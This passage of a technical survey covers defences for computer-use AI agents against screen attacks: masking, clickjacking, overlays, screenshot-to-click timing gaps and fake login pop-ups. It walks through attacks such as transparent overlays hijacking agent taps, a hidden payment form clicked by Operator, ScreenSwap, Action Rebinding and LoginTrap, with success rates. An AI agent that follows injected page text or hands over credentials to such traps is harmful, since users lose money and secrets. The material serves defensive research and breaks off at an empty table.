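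Newer models may resist many of these attacks without masking. Seip and colleagues chose ten tasks they considered hard and ran them through Anthropic's service with its default protections and without SA-CUA. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed two, both times sending a confidential sales report to an impostor with a similar e-mail address. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, because zero successful attacks in ten independent attempts is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 26%.

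Whether masking is worthwhile depends on how harmful a successful attack would be. Suppose masking stops every attack but lowers completion by 19.4 points, as SA-CUA did on OSWorld with GPT-5.6-Luna. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack and 20% of attacks succeed, an unprotected agent averages 0.0002 successful attacks per task. Masking is then worthwhile only if the harm from one successful attack is more than 0.194 / 0.0002 = 970 times the value of a completed task. That could easily be true for an agent that can send money or confidential files, but not for one that looks up opening hours. With Secure-CUA's average loss of 1.57 points, the threshold is about 79 times.

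### Fake dialogs behind a mask

None of the three groups tested its system on forged system dialogs. Seip and colleagues turned off the desktop's update notifications and closed any update banner before each screenshot, so their agents were unlikely to see genuine system messages either. We can only infer from the systems' designs how they would handle the grey box.

Hiding untrusted regions suits the case where a malicious advertiser draws the box on an honest airline's page. If the labels are correct, the planner sees only a placeholder or a black rectangle, so the quality of the imitation doesn't matter. The advertiser might still place the box over the Continue button. SA-CUA would refuse to click there, so the booking might fail, but the agent wouldn't approve anything. UCM's planner is allowed to click a placeholder if it seems to be a button or link needed for the task, so it could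 press a fake "Allow" button without being able to read it.

The planner shouldn't ask the isolated model whether a covered dialog is genuine. The isolated model would see the same imitation, and a false "yes" would still be a valid answer. Nikolić and colleagues describe a similar weakness when the planner looks for a project in a covered list. It asks the isolated model whether each entry has the right name, so an attacker who can get a "yes" for the wrong project can make the planner open it. SA-CUA doesn't allow yes-or-no questions to its isolated model because the harness can hardly verify the answers.

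#### A hostile site

If the airline's site is hostile, trusting its developer no longer works, and in UCM the attacker would supply the labels. Nikolić and colleagues assume the site's owner is honest and suggest using UCM only on an approved list of sites, and weaker defences on other sites.

SA-CUA also assumes that the user has approved the sites it works on. If a hostile site got onto the approved list, the check of page text wouldn't expose the fake box, because it only tests whether the site's operator wrote the text, and the operator did. The site could also disguise the box as a cookie notice by giving it the identifier of a known cookie-consent service, since the harness automatically uncovers elements with matching identifiers.

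The list of approved sites is therefore an important part of the defence. SA-CUA shouldn't trust a phishing site at an unapproved address, however accurately it copies a login window. The list can't protect against an approved site that an attacker has taken over.

#### A full-screen page

SA-CUA always leaves the browser's own controls visible. This is safe only if the harness identifies them correctly, because a full-screen page can draw a false address bar in the usual place. SA-CUA finds the controls through the accessibility tree instead of assuming a fixed area of the screen, so the page's rules should apply to everything the page draws. On an honest site, an imitation in a user's post would stay covered. But if the tree still listed the real toolbar at its old position, the harness might uncover the fake one. Seip and colleagues don't report testing this.

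SA-CUA covers the whole browser page if it can't find the page's address. A full-screen page that hides the address bar might therefore leave the planner with nothing to see, which is inconvenient but safe. Secure-CUA works inside the browser through Playwright, so its screenshots shouldn't contain a real address bar that the model could confuse with a fake one.

#### A remote desktop

A remote desktop often appears to the local computer as a single moving picture. The local accessibility tree has no separate nodes for the windows and buttons inside the picture, so SA-CUA would probably cover all of it and block every click. In UCM or Secure-CUA, someone could label the picture as trusted, but the planner would then see everything on the remote screen, including any fake dialogs. The harness would need to run on the remote computer or receive that computer's accessibility tree to mask only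 parts of the picture.

#### Another program on the same desktop

UCM and Secure-CUA mask only web content, so they have no labels for a dialog drawn by a local program. SA-CUA also handles documents inside desktop programs, but it trusts the programs' own menus and toolbars and assumes that attackers control neither the operating system nor any program's interface. A malicious program could break that assumption by drawing a fake system dialog in its own window, and SA-CUA might leave the dialog visible and let the agent click it. To reduce this risk, a harness could keep each window covered until the window's process has been matched to an approved program.

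## Making sure a click reaches the element the agent saw

Even if an agent picks the right button in the screenshot, its click can land on something else. The browser or operating system uses a hit test to determine which element receives a click at given coordinates. This is usually the visible element, but a page can let an invisible element receive clicks, or let clicks pass through a visible element to whatever is behind it.

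Clickjacking, also called UI redressing, exploits this gap by tricking someone into clicking a different element from the one they intended. In a typical attack, the attacker owns the outer page and embeds a document from another site, such as a payment form on a site where the victim is logged in. The attacker makes the form transparent and places its Pay button exactly over a harmless button. The victim tries to click the harmless button, but the payment site receives a genuine click from a logged-in customer.

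*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) also describes attacks that leave the real button visible. An attacker can cover the recipient and amount on a payment form but not the Pay button, or crop the form so that only the button shows. The victim then presses the button they meant to press without knowing whom they are paying or how much.

### Framing rules for websites

Websites first protected themselves with frame-busting scripts. Such a script checks whether its page is embedded in another page. If it is, the script usually tries to load it in the whole browser tab instead.

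Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *Busting Frame Busting*, found these scripts on 14% of Alexa's 500 most popular sites, including six of the top ten. Every script had a weakness. An attacker could cancel the script's attempt to change the page, or embed the site with scripts turned off but the victim's login still active. Some scripts allowed framing by trusted sites but checked their domain names too loosely. US Bank's script accepted any domain containing "usbank", including that of Husbanken, a Norwegian state bank. Only one site in the survey protected its mobile version.

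The X-Frame-Options header moved the check from the page to the browser. With this header, a site can forbid all framing or allow framing only by pages from its own origin. Microsoft introduced it in Internet Explorer 8, but only three of the 500 sites used it in 2010.

Mozilla's *implement Content Security Policy UI Safety frame-ancestors directive* describes a flaw in the own-origin setting. Firefox checked only the top document, so an attacker's frame could sit between two pages of the same site. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, now requires every surrounding document to share the page's origin. According to Website Spec, X-Frame-Options still can't hold a list of permitted outside origins.

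A newer rule, frame-ancestors, lets a site list who may embed its pages. It is part of Content Security Policy, a set of restrictions that a site sends for the browser to enforce. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy* explains that the browser checks every document around the page and cancels the load if any of them isn't on the list. All major browsers have supported the rule since January 2018. If a site sends both frame-ancestors and X-Frame-Options, Chromium follows only frame-ancestors, a change West describes in *CSP*.

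These rules protect only the pages that send them. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) found that about 15% of the sites it analysed protected themselves against clickjacking. The rules don't suit advertisements or "Like" buttons, which have to work on other people's pages. They also restrict only frames, not separate windows, so an attacker can still open a protected page in a pop-up and try to time it so that the user's click lands there.

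### Checking whether an element is visible

IntersectionObserver version 2 is for content embedded in other sites' pages. It lets a script in the embedded document check with the browser whether an element is visible. One aim of the proposal, according to *Intent to Implement*, was to establish trust between embedded documents and their host pages.

web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* sets out what the answer means. The browser may report an element as visible only if it can guarantee that no other content covers it and no visual effect alters it. Even an opacity of 99% makes the answer "not visible". The browser may wrongly report a visible element as hidden, but never the reverse. In the sample code, an advertisement counts a click only if it has been visible for at least 800 milliseconds.

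Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists the feature as supported in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari. In a browser without it, web.dev's sample code treats the advertisement as visible and gives no warning that the protection is missing.

A browser test published on Searchfox specifies that a fully transparent cover should not affect the visibility result, which leaves a further gap that matters more for agents. The rule makes sense for an advertiser, who wants to avoid paying for clicks on hidden advertisements. If a transparent cover takes the click, the advertisement never receives it. But an agent trying to click the advertisement would click the attacker's cover instead, while the browser reported the advertisement as visible.

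### Attacks on people, and a pixel comparison

Huang and colleagues proposed a defence called InContext, in which a site marks its sensitive elements. When someone clicks one, the browser takes a screenshot of that area and draws the element alone on a blank background. If the two images differ, the browser cancels the click. The comparison can catch a covered payment amount as well as a transparent button. The prototype added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click.

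In February 2012 the researchers tested three attacks, with simulated defences, on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They analysed the results of 2,064 participants.

| Attack | People who clicked the target | With one of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| A false mouse pointer, with the real one over a webcam "Allow" button | 31 of 72 | 3 of 72, when the screen around the button froze |
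| A permission window that appeared between the clicks of a double-click | 43 of 90 | 0 of 88, when the pointer had to leave the window and return |
| A fast clicking game that placed a "Like" button under the real pointer | 83 of 84 | 45 of 71, with several defences and a one-second delay |

The paper reports undefended rates of 43%, 47% and 98%. The 98% rate is weak evidence about clickjacking, because 83 of 84 people also clicked when the same game had no hidden element or false pointer. Many players noticed the button and pressed it anyway. When the researchers counted only people who clicked the first time their pointer entered the button, the defences reduced the rate from 92% to 1%.

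*Clickjacking Revisited*, a later paper, describes five attacks that a visibility check can't stop. They bypassed a proposed web standard based on InContext, with success rates from 20% to 99%. The attacks exploit human perception, so those rates don't carry over to AI models. InContext's comparison of what is drawn with what receives the click is still useful for an agent.

### Overlays on phones

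On Android, a window that one app draws over another can either take touches itself or let them pass through to the app underneath.

Cloak and Dagger, the 2017 Android research, used overlays that let the decisive touches reach the real buttons underneath. People thought they were following a harmless tutorial, but their touches switched on the accessibility service for a malicious app. Android already let apps discard touches that had passed through another app's window. The attack got around this by covering the explanation around a button and leaving a hole over the button itself.

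Since Android 12, the system has blocked many touches that pass through another app's overlay, even if the app underneath hasn't requested this protection. It doesn't help when the overlay intercepts the touch, because then no touch passes through for the system to block.

In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of overlay on nine mobile agents, including assistants built into phones, ordinary apps and research systems. Their malicious app put a fully transparent window over a control just before the agent tapped it. This hijacked the tap in all ten trials on seven of the agents. It failed every time on the other two, although the paper's introduction describes all nine as vulnerable.

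The researchers also drew fake controls, such as a second "Send" button near the real one. These fooled the five research systems in four to nine of ten trials, and one of the other agents in five of ten when it worked from screenshots. The remaining three agents never pressed a fake control. An agent might spot a second button by examining the screenshot carefully, but it can't detect a fully transparent window that way.

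In a longer demonstration, a user asked the agent Mobile-Agent-v2 to transfer money. A transparent window intercepted the agent's tap on the bank's confirmation button and opened the attacker's screen. Text on that screen then led the agent to enter a bank password from its memory.

Wu and colleagues changed Mobile-Agent-v2's harness so that it tied each action more closely to an element on the screen and checked the screen before acting. Transparent overlay attacks fell from ten successes in ten trials to none, and fake control attacks fell from nine successes to two. Because the researchers made several changes together, the results don't show how much each one contributed. They also don't report how many legitimate taps the new checks blocked.

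### What a pair of coordinates leaves out

Because a click usually reaches the harness as bare coordinates, the harness can't tell a correct click from a hijacked one.

Jones and colleagues demonstrated the result on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time. They built a blog page with a visible button marked "Enter the blog" and aligned it with a hidden payment form from another origin. The user asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the only button it could see, and the click submitted the simulated payment under the user's login.

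Operator didn't ask the user to confirm the payment, although payments should require confirmation. Whether it asked depended on the model recognising the action as sensitive, and the model had misidentified the action as opening a blog. The researchers describe the flaw as a timing problem, but the attack as they set it up could work on a page that never changes.

This was a single demonstration with no reported number of trials, and OpenAI has since added mitigations. A real payment site could also have prevented the attack by forbidding other sites to embed its form in a frame. But the agent's safety would then depend on every site where the user is logged in doing the same.

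### Checking the target and the reasoning separately

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, treat all such errors as one security problem. A "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its own authority because someone or something has misled it. In their version, the model means to click one element, but the coordinates belong to another:

e_actual ≠ e_perceived

A click may reach a different element from the one the agent saw because of an attacker, an ordinary mistake in locating a button, or a change to the screen before the click arrives.

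The researchers' own attack, ScreenSwap, assumes that malicious software controls the harness. The software swaps the pictures of two buttons in the screenshot before the model receives it. The model clicks what looks like "Acknowledge Alert", but the real button at those coordinates resets an administrator's credentials. Both pictures are genuine and come from the same program, so the model has nothing to detect.

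One defence is a separate checker that examines every proposed click. It compares a small crop of the screenshot around the click with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and the model's stated reasoning with examples of permitted and restricted intentions. If either comparison indicates danger, the checker blocks the click. The check took about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

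| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 260 screenshots of professional software, each with one correct click and three wrong ones | Blocked 87.4% of wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones |
| 20 cases with plain buttons such as "Send", where only the reasoning showed whether the action was harmful | The image check caught no harmful actions; the reasoning check caught them all without a false alarm |
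| 13 recreated desktop tasks, seven of them harmful | Blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones |

In the screenshot test, the image check decided whether to allow each click, and the reasoning check could only block additional clicks. Together they stopped 34 more wrong clicks than the image check alone, with no additional false alarms.

The false alarms would still be a serious problem in long tasks. If the checker blocks 11.2% of correct clicks and its errors are independent, an agent has about a 9% chance of making 20 correct clicks without interruption (0.888²⁰). The checker also needs examples from the software it will protect. With text examples from a different domain, it blocked every safe instruction.

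The test with plain buttons was easy for the reasoning check because the harmful reasoning openly described things like sending stolen keys. An agent that has fallen for clickjacking would give innocent reasons. In the Operator case, the crop would show "Enter the blog", because it shows what is drawn at the coordinates, not which element receives the click. The reasoning would also describe entering a blog, so the checker would probably allow the payment.

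### A hit test before every click

Jones and colleagues recommend checking, at the moment of the click, that the visible control matches the element behind it. A harness could do this check.

1. The model names its target along with the coordinates. It gives the kind of control, the label, and whether it expects the control to belong to the page, an embedded document, the browser or another program.
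2. The harness converts the coordinates to the units that the click will use. It then asks the operating system which window would receive input there.
3. If that window belongs to the browser, the harness asks the browser which element would receive the click. If the answer is an embedded frame, the harness repeats the test inside the frame.
4. The harness compares the result with the named target. On a mismatch, it doesn't click. It tells the model what it found and takes a new screenshot.

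Let t be the named target and h the element found by the hit test. The harness sends the click only if:

owner(t) = owner(h) ∧ origin(t) = origin(h) ∧ control(t) ≈ control(h)

The owner is the program responsible for the element, and the origin applies only to web content. The ≈ sign allows small differences in the label, such as capitalization. The harness should fill in the expected origin from the browser's record of the page, because a model could copy a false one from the screenshot.

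Like the window geometry, the hit test shouldn't come from a script in the page, because the site could tamper with it. A script in the outer page also can't inspect an element inside a third-party frame, according to web.dev. Chrome's debugging protocol has a command that finds the element at a point without relying on the site's code.

Suppose the travel agent has opened a hostile site, fares.example, on the 1920-by-1080 desktop described earlier. To press a button marked "Show fares", the model returns the screen coordinates (1200, 760). The page area begins at row 120, so the same point in page coordinates is (1200, 640).

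The site has placed a transparent frame from wallet.example, where the user is logged in, over page columns 1100 to 1399 and rows 600 to 699. This puts the click point at (100, 40) inside the frame, where the hit test finds a button marked "Pay now". The label and origin both differ from those in the model's output, so the harness blocks the click.

At 125% display scaling, the same screen pixel would be at (960, 608) in the browser's units. Subtracting the 96-unit toolbar gives (960, 512) within the page. A harness that skipped this conversion could test one element and click another.

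The table shows what the same procedure would do if something else lay at that point.

| What would receive the click | Owner and origin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The "Show fares" button | Browser, fares.example | Click |
| "Pay now" in a transparent frame | Browser, wallet.example | Refuse |
| A transparent window from another program | Another program | Refuse |
| A "Cancel" button beside the one the model meant | Browser, fares.example | Refuse |
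| A "Show fares" button that submits the user's details | Browser, fares.example | Click |

The procedure stops hidden frames, decoys that let clicks through, transparent windows and ordinary aiming errors. It would also stop ScreenSwap, but only if the check ran outside the compromised harness. On an Android phone, the check would need the operating system's record of which window receives a touch, because a list of the app's buttons wouldn't include the attacker's overlay.

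Checking the button, owner and origin doesn't stop an attacker who covers the amount on a payment form and leaves "Pay now" visible. If the agent means to pay, all three match. For payments, the harness could add a comparison like InContext's, or read the recipient and amount from the payment document.

The check will also reject some legitimate clicks. Many sites put a transparent file field over a decorated upload button, so a hit test returns the field instead of the visible button, as it might in a clickjacking attack. A hit test on a button's text may return the text instead of the button, so the harness has to look for the control that contains it. A developer can reduce false rejections by tolerating small differences in labels within the same origin, while always refusing an unexpected program or origin. None of these studies measured how often the full procedure would reject a legitimate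 click.

### When the hostile page owns the button

Neither the hit test nor a framing rule can stop the attack in the last row of the table, in which fares.example uses its own button to deceive the agent. A framing rule like frame-ancestors lets wallet.example refuse to appear inside fares.example, but this attack doesn't need to embed another site, so the browser has no framing rule to apply.

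The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a phishing attack that loads a company's real website in a frame and draws a fake login form over it. If the company forbids framing, the browser shows an error message in place of the real site, but the fake form still appears in front and works. A person may find this suspicious, but an agent could type the password anyway.

The hit test would correctly report that the form belongs to the attacker's origin. That helps if the harness uses the origin to decide whether the agent may enter a password there. If the harness only checks that the click reaches the form the model chose, it will deliver the click to the attacker's form.

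A hostile page can exploit even a click that submits nothing, because browsers generally require the user to interact with a page before it can open a pop-up, show a file picker or switch to full screen. A harness can block these actions by default on unfamiliar sites and allow one only when the user's task calls for it.

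## Handling changes between the screenshot and the click

A hit test finds the element that would receive a click now, but the model chose where to click based on an earlier screenshot. Security researchers call the interval between observing a state and acting on it a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. In the classic example, a program checks that it may open a file, an attacker makes the file's name point to a different file, and the program then opens the wrong one.

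In April 2026, Xu measured the gap on ten tasks from OSWorld, with Claude Opus 4.6 operating an Ubuntu virtual machine. The mean was 6.51 seconds, and individual gaps ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. An average step looked like this:

1. At 0 seconds, the harness captures the screen.
2. For about six seconds, the model works out what to do. The screen can change, but the model's picture of it doesn't.
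3. At 6.51 seconds, the harness sends the click.

If the model returns several actions at once, as Anthropic's tool allows, the later ones rely on an even older screenshot.

A screen change just before a click can misdirect it even without an attacker. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that tries to send a message but answers an incoming call because the call screen appears just before the tap. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows an advertisement on the Forbes home page that loads late and covers the area a user meant to click.

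Most changes on a screen are harmless. Jiang and colleagues define a vulnerability with two conditions:

s_c ≠ s_u ∧ Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state when the agent looked, s_u is the state when it acted, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. A clock that advances by a minute meets only the first condition, while a new button under the click point meets both.

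### Three attacks on a desktop

Xu tested three ways for a program in the user's session to exploit the gap between the screenshot and the click. Each attack started one second after the screenshot. The agent attempted three tasks 15 times for each attack.

In the notification attack, the program opened a window that looked like an alert, either a small banner in the corner, a dialog in the centre, or a window that filled the screen. In the window focus attack, the program kept a small window hidden until after the screenshot, so the screenshot showed only the real shop. It then raised the window over the shop's "Place Order" button. In the page change attack, the attacker added a transparent layer to the shop's page that caught the click and sent the order form to a different address.

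| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen notification | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Transparent layer in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The table shows the share of trials in which the attack redirected the agent's click. With Claude, neither the corner banner nor the central dialog redirected a click in any trial. The banner was too far from the target, and the dialog usually led the agent to report that it couldn't continue.

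That report suggests the agent had seen the dialog, even though the dialog was supposed to appear after the screenshot. Xu's summary also lists the full-screen window as visible when the agent looked. The notification results are therefore weaker evidence about timing than the results from the other two attacks.

Xu had positioned the hidden window for Claude's usual click point, and Qwen clicked 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge, so Qwen's 0% doesn't show that it detected the window. An attacker who knew which model the agent used could move the window to that model's usual click point.

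### Comparing the screen again before the click

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It has three layers, any of which can cancel the click.

1. **Click area.** The harness compares a 160-by-160-pixel square around the target, using a standard measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. It cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. Harmless changes scored above 0.97, and the raised window averaged 0.54.
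2. **Whole screen.** Outside that square, the harness counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. It cancels the click if they exceed 0.2% of the total. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, that is about 4,100 pixels, roughly the area of a 64-by-64 square. The corner banner changed 1.1%.
3. **Open windows.** The harness compares the lists of open windows from the two moments. It cancels the click if a new window has a word such as "security" or "warning" in its title.

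The window check is the weakest because an attacker can choose a title without the words it checks for. It also missed the window focus attack, since the hidden window was on both lists.

Some genuine notifications never appear on the window list. On Xu's Ubuntu desktop, the compositor (the program that combines all the windows into one picture) draws notification banners itself, so they show up in a screenshot but have no separate window to list. The whole-screen comparison can detect them. A harness that uses the window list to spot fakes needs to allow for these banners, or it will wrongly reject them.

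With Claude, the three layers stopped all 135 notification attacks and all 45 window focus attacks. But they stopped only one of the 45 page change attacks, and that was because an unrelated browser animation exceeded the threshold. The layers added less than 0.1 seconds per click.

A transparent layer changes no pixels, so comparing the two screenshots can't detect it at any threshold. The layer is also part of the page, so it doesn't add an entry to the list of windows. A hit test just before the click would find it. If the attacker changed only the form's destination, though, the hit test would still find the right button, and the harness would have to check the destination in the DOM. Xu proposes a DOM check but didn't build one.

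Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9.5%. The thresholds were also set on a quiet desktop. A video or rotating advertisement larger than 64 by 64 pixels could make the whole-screen rule cancel every click on a page. On such pages, a developer could keep that rule for sensitive clicks and use the click-area comparison and a hit test for the rest.

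### Page changes in browser agents

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on five live websites and nine pages they built. They looked at three kinds of change: elements that appear or move, information that changes, and steps that expire.

Seven agents clicked the wrong thing whenever the layout changed. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, resisted every layout change because they select an element in the page instead of a position on the screen. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if the element disappears, the click usually fails. Midscene also read the page's structure, but it failed every layout test because it still clicked by coordinates.

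All ten agents failed when information changed. In one test, the user wanted a plane ticket for no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding, and the agent pressed the same purchase button as before. The next page didn't show the new price, so the agent had no later chance to notice.

Some of the other failures show only that agents are slow. Two tests on live sites required agents to give the current price of a stock or Bitcoin, which changed every few seconds. An outdated answer counted as a vulnerability. In the expiry tests, agents took too long to submit a one-time password or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

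The researchers' defence monitors the page for changes while the model processes the screenshot. One browser feature reports edits to the DOM, and another reports changes in an element's size. If either detects a change before the agent acts, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added this defence to OpenAI's sample agent and ran all 14 tests ten times each. Without it, every test produced at least one failure. A written warning about page changes made no difference, but there were no failures with the monitors. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

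A cancelled action counted as a success in this test, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks the protected agent finished. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary advertisements and widgets can cause unnecessary stops. The monitors cover embedded documents only if they come from the page's own origin, so they wouldn't detect a change inside a payment company's frame. They can also miss an animation that moves a button without editing the DOM or changing the button's size.

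### Switching apps on Android

Qian and colleagues first described their attack, Action Rebinding, in January 2026. The user asks an agent to do something, such as writing a note, in an app that the attacker controls. The app shows an ordinary button in the same place as a more dangerous button in another app. While the model processes the screenshot, the attacker's app opens the other app, and the agent taps the dangerous button.

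Android lets an app in the foreground open another without special permission, and the agents had no way to tie a tap to a particular app. The attacker needs to know the target app's layout and roughly how long the agent takes, but could measure both beforehand on a similar phone.

The researchers tested six agents, whose average gaps between screenshot and click ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. Redirecting a single tap worked every time. The attack also succeeded on at least ten of 15 harmful tasks with every agent. The tasks included sending a text message and installing an app.

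Longer attacks exploit the agent's attempts to recover. When the agent notices that it is in the wrong app, it often returns to the attacker's app, which then sets up the next tap. Telling an agent to stay within certain apps made these attacks more reliable, because the agent went straight back. A harness that checked which app was in front just before each tap could have blocked the tap.

Confirmation dialogs helped only when the agent found them unexpected. Agents approved a file deletion in 1 of 60 trials after seeing an unrelated screen, but in 34 of 60 after the attacker's app showed a message about freeing storage space. Qian and colleagues call for defences that keep an action tied to the context the agent observed, but they didn't build any.

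### Delays designed for people

Browsers have dealt with a human version of this problem since at least 2004. *Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) describes a page that asks the visitor to type a word ending in "y". Just before the visitor types the last letter, the page tries to install software. The browser's security dialog appears, and typing the "y" presses its Yes button.

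The usual remedy is to keep the dangerous button inactive for a short time, originally three seconds in Firefox. According to a Mozilla discussion, the delay should begin only when the prompt becomes visible, because people can't react to it before then. The Cancel button can work immediately. Chromium's *Add double-click protection to bubbles* similarly makes permission prompts ignore mouse and touch input briefly after they appear.

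*Web-Facing Change PSA* (Zager, 2023) describes a related rule in Chromium, which discards clicks on an embedded frame from another origin if the frame has recently moved within the page. Developers discussing an early version in *Intent to Implement and Ship* mention thresholds of 500 milliseconds and 10 pixels.

An attacker can get around a delay by letting it run out while something covers the prompt. In *install delay should stop+reset when Software Installation dialog loses focus*, Ruderman described a page that opens a window over an installation dialog and persuades the user to double-click. The first click closes the window and the second presses the dialog's button. He proposed restarting the delay whenever the dialog regains focus.

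Yibelo (2024) described a similar attack on websites, called DoubleClickjacking. A window asks the user to double-click. Behind it, the attacker loads a real page that asks for access to the user's account. The top window closes as soon as the user presses the mouse button for the first click, and the second click lands on the real page's approval button. Rules that stop other sites from loading a page in a frame don't help, because the attack doesn't use a frame.

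Yibelo suggests that sites disable sensitive buttons until the visitor moves the mouse or presses Tab. *Attacker Techniques* (Lawrence, 2024) recommends a delay of about 500 milliseconds to one second, which restarts when the window moves or gains focus. Either measure should help if an agent's harness sends a double-click as a single action, since the two clicks arrive close together at the same point. But many harnesses move the pointer before an ordinary click, which would enable the buttons in Yibelo's scheme.

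These delays are designed for a user who is watching the screen and will stop when something unexpected appears. An agent that has already taken its screenshot won't see the prompt until it takes another. If a permission prompt appears one second after the screenshot, a half-second delay ends at 1.5 seconds. The average click in Xu's measurements comes at 6.5 seconds, when the Allow button is already active. Even Firefox's original three-second delay would have ended 2.5 seconds before the click. To cover the slowest step Xu measured, the delay would have to last more than 13 seconds.

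### The time left after a re-check

A re-check shortens the gap but doesn't remove it, because the screen can change after the check. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between their final check and the action.

Suppose the travel agent is about to press Continue on the airline's passenger page. The click arrives at 6.51 seconds, Xu's average, and the harness makes its final check 0.13 seconds earlier, at 6.38. The site triggers a genuine permission prompt whose Allow button appears over Continue. The browser ignores clicks on the prompt for the first half-second after it appears.

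| Prompt appears | Re-check alone | Browser delay alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Cancels the click | Click presses Allow | No permission granted |
| 6.20 s | Cancels the click | Browser ignores the click | No permission granted |
| 6.45 s | Click presses Allow | Browser ignores the click | No permission granted |

The re-check handles prompts that appear while the model is thinking, and the browser's delay handles those that appear afterwards. Together they cover the whole period between the screenshot and the click if the delay is longer than the time between the re-check and the click. The harness must also detect the prompt, either in a desktop screenshot or in the browser's own record. Developers should test whether their browser applies the delay to clicks sent through an automation interface, because these clicks may bypass it.

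Ordinary page content has no such delay, so an attacker can try to change it in the last 0.13 seconds. Jiang and colleagues estimate the attacker's best chance by assuming that the agent's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds. If w is the time left after the check, and is shorter than that range, then:

best chance = w / (b − a)

The tested agent took about 10 to 15 seconds to think, so an attack timed to land within that 5-second range has at best a 0.13/5, or 2.6%, chance of success. In real trials, attacks at a fixed time succeeded 2 times in 1,000 and attacks at random times 3 times in 1,000. At 0.3% per click, an attacker who could try on 20 clicks would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. But most failed attempts would trigger the re-check, so a harness can reduce this risk by leaving the site after a few cancelled clicks.

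If the harness moves the pointer to the target before pressing the button, the page can detect the movement and make its change then, so the attacker may not need to guess the timing. The 2.6% limit doesn't apply to this attack, which Jiang and colleagues didn't test.

### Making the check and the click one operation

To close the gap completely, the program that delivers the click has to do the checking. Jiang and colleagues propose two ways a browser could support this. It could briefly freeze part of a page, blocking edits, layout changes and new overlays until the click is complete. Or the harness could send each click with a condition:

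deliver the click only if the target's identity, position and relevant attributes still match

The browser would test the condition and deliver the click without letting the page change in between. If the condition failed, the browser would return an error, and the agent would take a new screenshot. The same idea could work outside the browser, but the operating system would have to check the condition because another program's window can cover the page. On Android, the condition would include the app that the agent expects to receive the tap.

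Jiang and colleagues found no general browser feature of this kind, but a harness can come close within one document. Because browsers normally finish running one script in a page before starting another, a harness could use a single script to check a button and activate it without the site's scripts running in between. The script should run in a separate environment that the site's code can't alter. Browsers don't treat a scripted click as a real user action, so it may fail to open a pop-up or file picker.

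None of these methods can stop information on a website's server from changing. The airline could raise the fare after the browser has checked the page but before the server receives the order. The user's $600 limit would be enforced only if the order included it as a maximum price and the airline's server rejected the order if the fare was higher.

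## Handling logins, permission prompts and approvals

An agent can often recover from a wrong click on an ordinary button, but it can't take back a password it has sent to the wrong site. A permission or payment may also take effect as soon as the agent approves it. The harness should therefore rely as little as possible on the model's judgement of the screen for logins, permission prompts and approvals.

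### Pages that make signing in look necessary

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which an attacker uses a web page to tell an agent that it must sign in to continue. The attacker copies a real page and adds a pop-up with a sign-in link and a close button. The link leads to a login form that the attacker also controls. The attacker doesn't know the user's task or which agent and model will visit the page.

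The attacker uses a model to summarise the page and draft a pop-up with a reason for signing in that fits the page. Two other models then predict what an agent would do next, and one of them is reminded to avoid suspicious instructions. If both predict that the agent would follow the link, the attacker keeps the draft. Otherwise, the first model revises it.

The researchers copied 80 pages and ran 1,175 ordinary tasks on them, such as searching for information. They first tested four models with the open-source agent Browser-Use. On average, the agents followed the link in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86%. With each model, the attack worked on every page at least once in nine attempts. Across three agent designs that all used GPT-4o, the attack's average success rate was 79%.

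Persistence made some agents more vulnerable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 usually completed the form after following the link, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped partway or returned to the original task.

The test included no genuine logins, so it can't show whether an agent could resist the attack and still sign in when a task required it. The researchers also gave the agents the secrets as background information for each task. An agent can't type a password it doesn't have into a fake form, so part of the remedy is to keep passwords away from the model.

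Guo and colleagues recommend that agents consider whether the user's task requires a login. A harness can determine much of this before the agent opens any page by listing the accounts the task may use. For the flight to Hawaii, the list might contain only the user's airline account.

### How the user's wording changes the result

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on both fake and genuine logins. In the main test, the user gives the agent an address and asks it to sign in to one of 15 fictional services. Half of the 512 cases are phishing attempts with a fault such as a misspelled domain, an unencrypted connection or a certificate warning. The agents receive the address and the page's text instead of a screenshot, so the test measures how well they judge a destination rather than recognise a fake by sight.

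The researchers varied how the user phrased the request. A neutral user asked the agent to sign in, while a cautious one asked it to verify the site first.

| Model | Neutral: leaked | Neutral: genuine login not completed | Cautious: leaked | Cautious: genuine login not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
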